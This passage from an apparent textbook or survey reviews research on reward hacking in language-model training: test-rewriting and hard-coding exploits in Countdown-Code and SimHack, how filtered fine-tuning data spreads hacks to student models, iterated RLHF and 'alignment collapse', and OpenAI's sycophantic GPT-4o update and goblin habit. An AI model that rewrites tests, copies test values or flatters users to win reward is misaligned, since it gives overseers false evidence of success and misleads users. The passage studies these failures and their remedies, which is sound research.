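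Other parts of the training recipe can outweigh the starting frequency. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems whose tests had loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. Some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset. With the same starting policy, drawing more responses per prompt could make the onset earlier, and changing the learning rate or the order of the prompts also shifted it. These findings are compatible with Lyu's result because Lyu compared patterns within a run, where the recipe is the same for all of them.

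The common practice of teaching easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems until late in training, and correct solutions to them are rare and compete only weakly with hacks. This is consistent with the explanation for Lyu's hard prompts.

### Mistakes that many prompts share

A pattern's exposure is the sum of the rewards it earns across prompts. Summing them makes sense only if a reward on one prompt makes the pattern more likely on others. In one of Deng's environments, ordinary wrong programs often passed the example tests. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer but eventually dominated, possibly because hard-coding is the same trick on every problem, while the mistakes in ordinary wrong programs differ from one program to the next.

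Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a network small enough that they could compute every response's probability exactly. The network learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and the checker accepted one wrong answer to each. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the checker's false-positive rate.

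Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers to each problem were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average after training was 16.0%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

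When many problems share a network, a wrong answer becomes more likely with training on problems whose checker accepts it and less likely with training on problems whose checker rejects it. To a first approximation, the answer spreads if the share of its appearances that earn a reward exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. This is again the condition $\text{FPR} > q$, except that Li and colleagues also weight each appearance by how strongly an update on one problem affects the others. A flaw that depends on the details of one prompt may therefore be less dangerous than its false-positive rate on that prompt suggests. However, the evidence comes from a network with about 100,000 parameters, and nobody has measured these weights in a real language model.

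### How filtered training data can teach an exploit

Lyu and colleagues planted their patterns deliberately, but ordinary fine-tuning data can have the same effect. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) traced one way this happens in *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine a few numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and returns both files. It can solve the problem as given, change the problem into an easier one, or change the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the answer solves the original problem.

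The supervised fine-tuning data came from about 16,000 worked examples collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of those kept were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, for instance by rewriting the test.

Checking examples with the training reward is common, but it can't remove this fault. A hack passes the test by definition, so the filter keeps every hack and removes only honest failures. On hard problems, where many attempts fail, filtering can raise the share of hacks. If a teacher solves 40% of a set of problems, hacks 10% and fails the rest, hacks make up 20% of the examples that remain. Fine-tuning on those examples then increases exposure by making the policy more likely to produce hacks that the reward is certain to accept.

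Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The others improved at the real task. After fine-tuning on the filtered examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked at first, but their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues can't say which differences in size, architecture or pretraining made some models resistant.

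They also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking generally began earlier when the share of hacks was larger. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share, while Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at 19% with the smallest share and at 45% or more with the larger ones. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, yet it made Llama-3.2-3B hack far more often than the original data did. So the proportion of hacks appears to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

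Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced the form of the exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the comparison can't prove that the examples determined the method. But the result is what one would expect if reinforcement learning amplifies whichever exploit the policy already produces.

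### Remedies for a contaminated starting policy

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The most effective was to check the fine-tuning examples against the true reward and remove the hacks before training. After fewer than 200 examples were removed, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This filtering requires a reliable way to recognize correct answers, but it is done only once, on a fixed dataset.

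The next best remedy was to keep the contaminated data but subtract 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 that each hack received. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, which makes sense because with a penalty of 0.25 a hack still gets 0.75, while an honest failure gets nothing. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. In this environment a program can catch every hack by checking whether the model altered the files, but many exploits leave no such evidence.

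Changing the prompt gave worse results. Telling the model not to alter the test reduced hacking, but the true reward stabilized near 0.4 with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. Inoculation prompting instead tells the model about the loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The model hacked on nearly every problem during training and almost never after the instruction was removed, but its true reward fell early on and recovered only partly.

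Warnings can even speed up exploitation. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, the secretly rewarded word was the name of a metal. An instruction not to write about metals made the 1B model start exploiting the reward at step 41 instead of step 64, and a 3B model at step 53 instead of step 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely, even in an instruction to avoid them. The post reports only one starting step for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

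### Auditing the policy and the scorer together

A team can estimate exposure before training by sampling the starting policy, finding the wrong responses that the scorer accepts, and grouping them by the trick they share. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for each policy and difficulty level, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a trick appears in none of the 4,000 samples, its exposure is very likely below 0.19 rewards per step.

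An exposure threshold from one training recipe may be wrong for another. In Lyu's main runs, no type with an exposure below 1.92 became common. But Prime Intellect's rarest word started at about 0.2 rewards per step, with 128 responses per batch, and came to appear in nearly half of the responses. An audit is therefore more reliable for ranking flaws than for declaring a scorer safe.

A few small runs may help predict when hacking will start. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or another failure on each prompt. It learns from real runs how an outcome on one prompt affects the others. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6B model, it predicted the median onset of hacking for eight unseen recipes with a 4B model to within 11.3% on average, while estimates from five actual runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%. Four new prompt orders chosen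 with the simulator delayed hacking by an average of 97% compared with four standard ones.

An audit can also show which flaw to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two patches to a checker that accepted some wrong answers. Both patches removed the same number of these answers, but one removed a wrong answer shared by all the problems, while the other removed a different one from each problem. After training, the policy was right 98.7% of the time with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate the gap grew to 38 points, although the proxy reward was at least 0.97 in every case. After any such fix, the team needs to compute exposure again without the patched flaw, since Lyu's policies needed only 10 to 20 more steps to exploit the next one.

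## How errors carry over into later training rounds and later models

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The latest policy usually generates the responses for the next round of comparisons. Its responses can also become SFT examples for its successor, or for a smaller "student" model that learns to imitate it. Habits that the policy picked up in one round are therefore present in the training data for the next.

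If a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, whether the next round removes the habit depends on who or what checks the policy's outputs. Raters who can spot the exploit will mark those outputs down in the new comparisons. If raters instead score them as highly as the reward model did, or an automatic filter passes them, the next model learns the habit again.

### What a new round needs in order to correct a fault

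In the bug-fixing example from the first section, the policy trained with $\beta = 0.25$ still wrote enough real fixes (A) for careful labelers to mark down the confident patch that breaks the program (C). If the first run had used $\beta = 0.1$, the closed form would give C a probability of 99.95% and A only 0.05%. About one in 1,000 new pairs would then compare an A with a C. Even with a perfect new reward model, a run that continued from this policy would have almost no real fixes to reward, because only 0.7% of GRPO groups of 16 responses would contain one.

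Restarting from the SFT policy brings A back to 10% of responses. But the new comparisons can't show that A is better than the polite reply that changes nothing (B), because the collapsed policy almost never writes a B. Only the old comparisons show this, which suggests restarting the policy and keeping them.

### Four rounds with different things carried forward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices over four rounds of the loop. They used a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7B reward model labeled the pairs in place of humans. They then fitted a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a tiny KL coefficient of 0.0001. They ran nearly every setting eight times.

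| Carried forward | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Latest only, the mean or lowest score of all so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M models, but the mean and lowest scores improved greatly with 160M models |
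| Policy | SFT policy, latest policy, or a blend | The SFT policy was the most reliable start, and the latest policy often failed to recover |

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, policies restarted from SFT still had a positive gold reward at that distance under all three data options. This was true even when the reward model was trained only on the latest comparisons, and so on no more data than the first round's reward model. Fresh comparisons therefore helped by covering the policy's newer outputs.

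The advantage of pooling can be explained mostly by the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons as the latest data alone. An equal-sized sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest data, so the experiment gives little evidence that old comparisons contain information the new ones lack.

The policy's starting point mattered more. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled their preference data the same way but restarted from SFT improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, which fits the example with $\beta = 0.1$. Blending the trained policy's weights with its starting weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had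 overoptimized badly did not recover. Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference policy during training to preserve coverage. This also continues from the latest policy, so it could fail in the same way when the reward is only a proxy.

Extra rounds helped less after the third. Even when the average proxy and gold rewards were close, their distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its start, so some overoptimization remained in every setting. Restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned. Because the gold reward model supplied all the labels, they were never wrong by the standard used to judge the results, so the experiment tests only faults that new comparisons can expose.

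### Faults that new data repeats

Biased labelers change the picture. In the earlier example of sycophancy, labelers who preferred agreement with probability $p = 0.6$ raised it from 30% to 39% in one round with $\beta = 1$. If every round continues from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the same labelers multiply the odds again each time:

$$\text{odds after } k \text{ rounds} = \text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k/\beta}.$$

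Agreement reaches 49% after two rounds and 68% after four. It stays at 39% if every round restarts from the SFT model. Restarting keeps the bias from compounding, but collecting more labels from the same people will not remove it.

Retraining can also fail when a team knows exactly which habits to correct. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35B Qwen3.5 model to reply as a clinical counselor, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout training, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", and many asked several questions at once.

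The team listed 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a response with none of them beat a response with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, MindEval again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not reveal these problems.

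This may be partly due to how the team chose the new comparisons. A reply could be the preferred one only if it scored above the 75th percentile on the old reward model. The comparisons could therefore correct the listed habits while reinforcing anything else the old reward model overrated. Having people choose the preferred replies afresh might have worked better, but the paper doesn't test this.

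Baldo and colleagues got better results by correcting the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favor, and may write a new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty lapses once the sampled responses no longer trigger it. With this method, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, but the advantage was just as large with Kimi K3 as the judge, at 4.05 against 3.59. The method can react only to habits that several responses already show, so it limits exploitation without preventing it.

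### When a policy distorts its next reward model

Since the policy writes the reward model's next training data, what it exploits now affects how the reward model scores later. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would do if it took this into account. It would maximize the effective reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle.$$

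Here $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters from giving this response slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score. If the reward model learns by minimizing its squared error against the true utility $U$, a simplified version of the second term is

$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\|^2,$$

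where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The term is negative for overrated responses and positive for underrated ones, so a farsighted policy would avoid exploits that retraining is about to correct. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves the term out. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then seeks out overrated responses, and that retraining on them can reinforce the reward model's errors, a cycle they call alignment collapse.

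Correct labels may not stop this, even though retraining on them should lower the scores of overrated responses. In their small simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility. A larger reward model could substantially improve the result without changing the policy's objective. The main simulation also kept only the latest 50 responses and added five per round, so each response dropped out of the training data after ten rounds. Wolf likewise found better results with larger reward models and pooled data.

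In practice $U$ is unknown, so the method estimates the correction from how a response's score changed at the last retraining. Suppose two candidate responses both score 2.0 now, but the previous reward model gave the first 2.6 and the second 1.7. The first response's score fell, which suggests that it was overrated and may still be, so the method picks the second.

They tried a version of this correction for pairwise comparisons on a 1B Llama policy over 500 rounds, training only the final layer of the reward model. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy 242 times and the ordinary one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that consulted the labeler when choosing between candidates won 440 to 256, but it had information that ordinary training lacked. Neither comparison shows the ordinary policy getting worse from round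 to round. The results suggest that the correction is a modest improvement, but they don't establish how often alignment collapse happens in language models.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, it tests many small post-training changes separately, then combines them into one model.

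The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

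Small changes can add up in this way even when none of them would cause a problem alone. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user originally earns 1 point less reward than correcting them, and two changes each raise the score for agreement by 0.6. Either change alone would leave agreement 0.4 points behind, but together they put it 0.2 points ahead, and training begins to favor agreement.

Several checks missed the problem. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. People in a small user trial seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched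 anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company monitored the new model for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could go back because the fault came from a single update and an earlier model was still available.

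OpenAI promised in its first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025) quotes the company's admission in that announcement that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

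The case fits the theory that a bias in approval becomes a stronger habit in the policy. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a comparison model trained without the user ratings, so the ratings may have been the main cause or only one of several.

### A verbal habit that outlived its reward

Rolling back a release doesn't help once a habit has entered the training data for the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

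Responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting with instructions to be playful, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. When OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score those with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

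The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. This would happen if training raised the log-probability of "goblin" by about the same amount regardless of the prompt. A word that appears in one response in 100 under one prompt and one in 10,000 under another would then become twice as common under both, so the habit would look confined to the first prompt long after it had begun to spread.

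Baldo and colleagues saw rewarded habits spread similarly in a separate creative writing experiment. Almost all the stories came to include the word "galactic". The reward model scored only the finished stories, but the policy's reasoning before each one also became repetitive. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The overuse of goblins then carried over into later OpenAI models. The company had used responses generated during reinforcement learning as SFT examples, and it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned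 goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

There is direct evidence that the reward favored the words, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the SFT examples and how much from other parts of training. This case is also unusually easy to trace because a search for a few words finds it. Filtering still requires judgment, since most of the mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

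### Cheating that spreads to new tasks and students

Learned cheating can also spread between tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems whose tests they could rewrite, then gave them ordinary programming problems from benchmarks such as HumanEval. The models could see only up to three of the tests for each problem. An AI monitor counted a solution as cheating if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them.

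The models that had learned to hack the arithmetic problems also cheated on HumanEval, without any training on it. Copying test values is different from rewriting a test file, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one exploit. However, both tasks involve code and visible tests, so this experiment provides little evidence about behavior outside programming. Khalifa and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, as having found the same kind of test tampering in production training environments.

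Their results also show how quickly cheating could build up over generations of models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from SFT data with 1.2% hacks and ended up hacking in 85% of its responses when sampled normally. If that model became the next teacher and its examples went through the same test, which passes every hack, at least 85% of the new dataset would be hacks. A student trained on that dataset would start out cheating on most problems.

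Honest solutions would become scarce at the same time. Khalifa and colleagues saw some models start hacking when their progress on the real task stalled, and others stop producing correct solutions they had produced earlier. A later round then has few good responses to reinforce, even with a perfect scorer, as in the example with $\beta = 0.1$.

It is less clear whether mixing in more clean data would protect a student. In experiments with small models, Khalifa and colleagues found that the share of hacks in the SFT data mattered more than their number, so dilution should help. But Souly and colleagues (2025), who studied deliberately poisoned data, found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model regardless of dataset size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their much smaller models need a higher concentration of bad examples to learn from them. If so, an amount of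 contamination that is harmless in a small trial could still teach a larger student to cheat.
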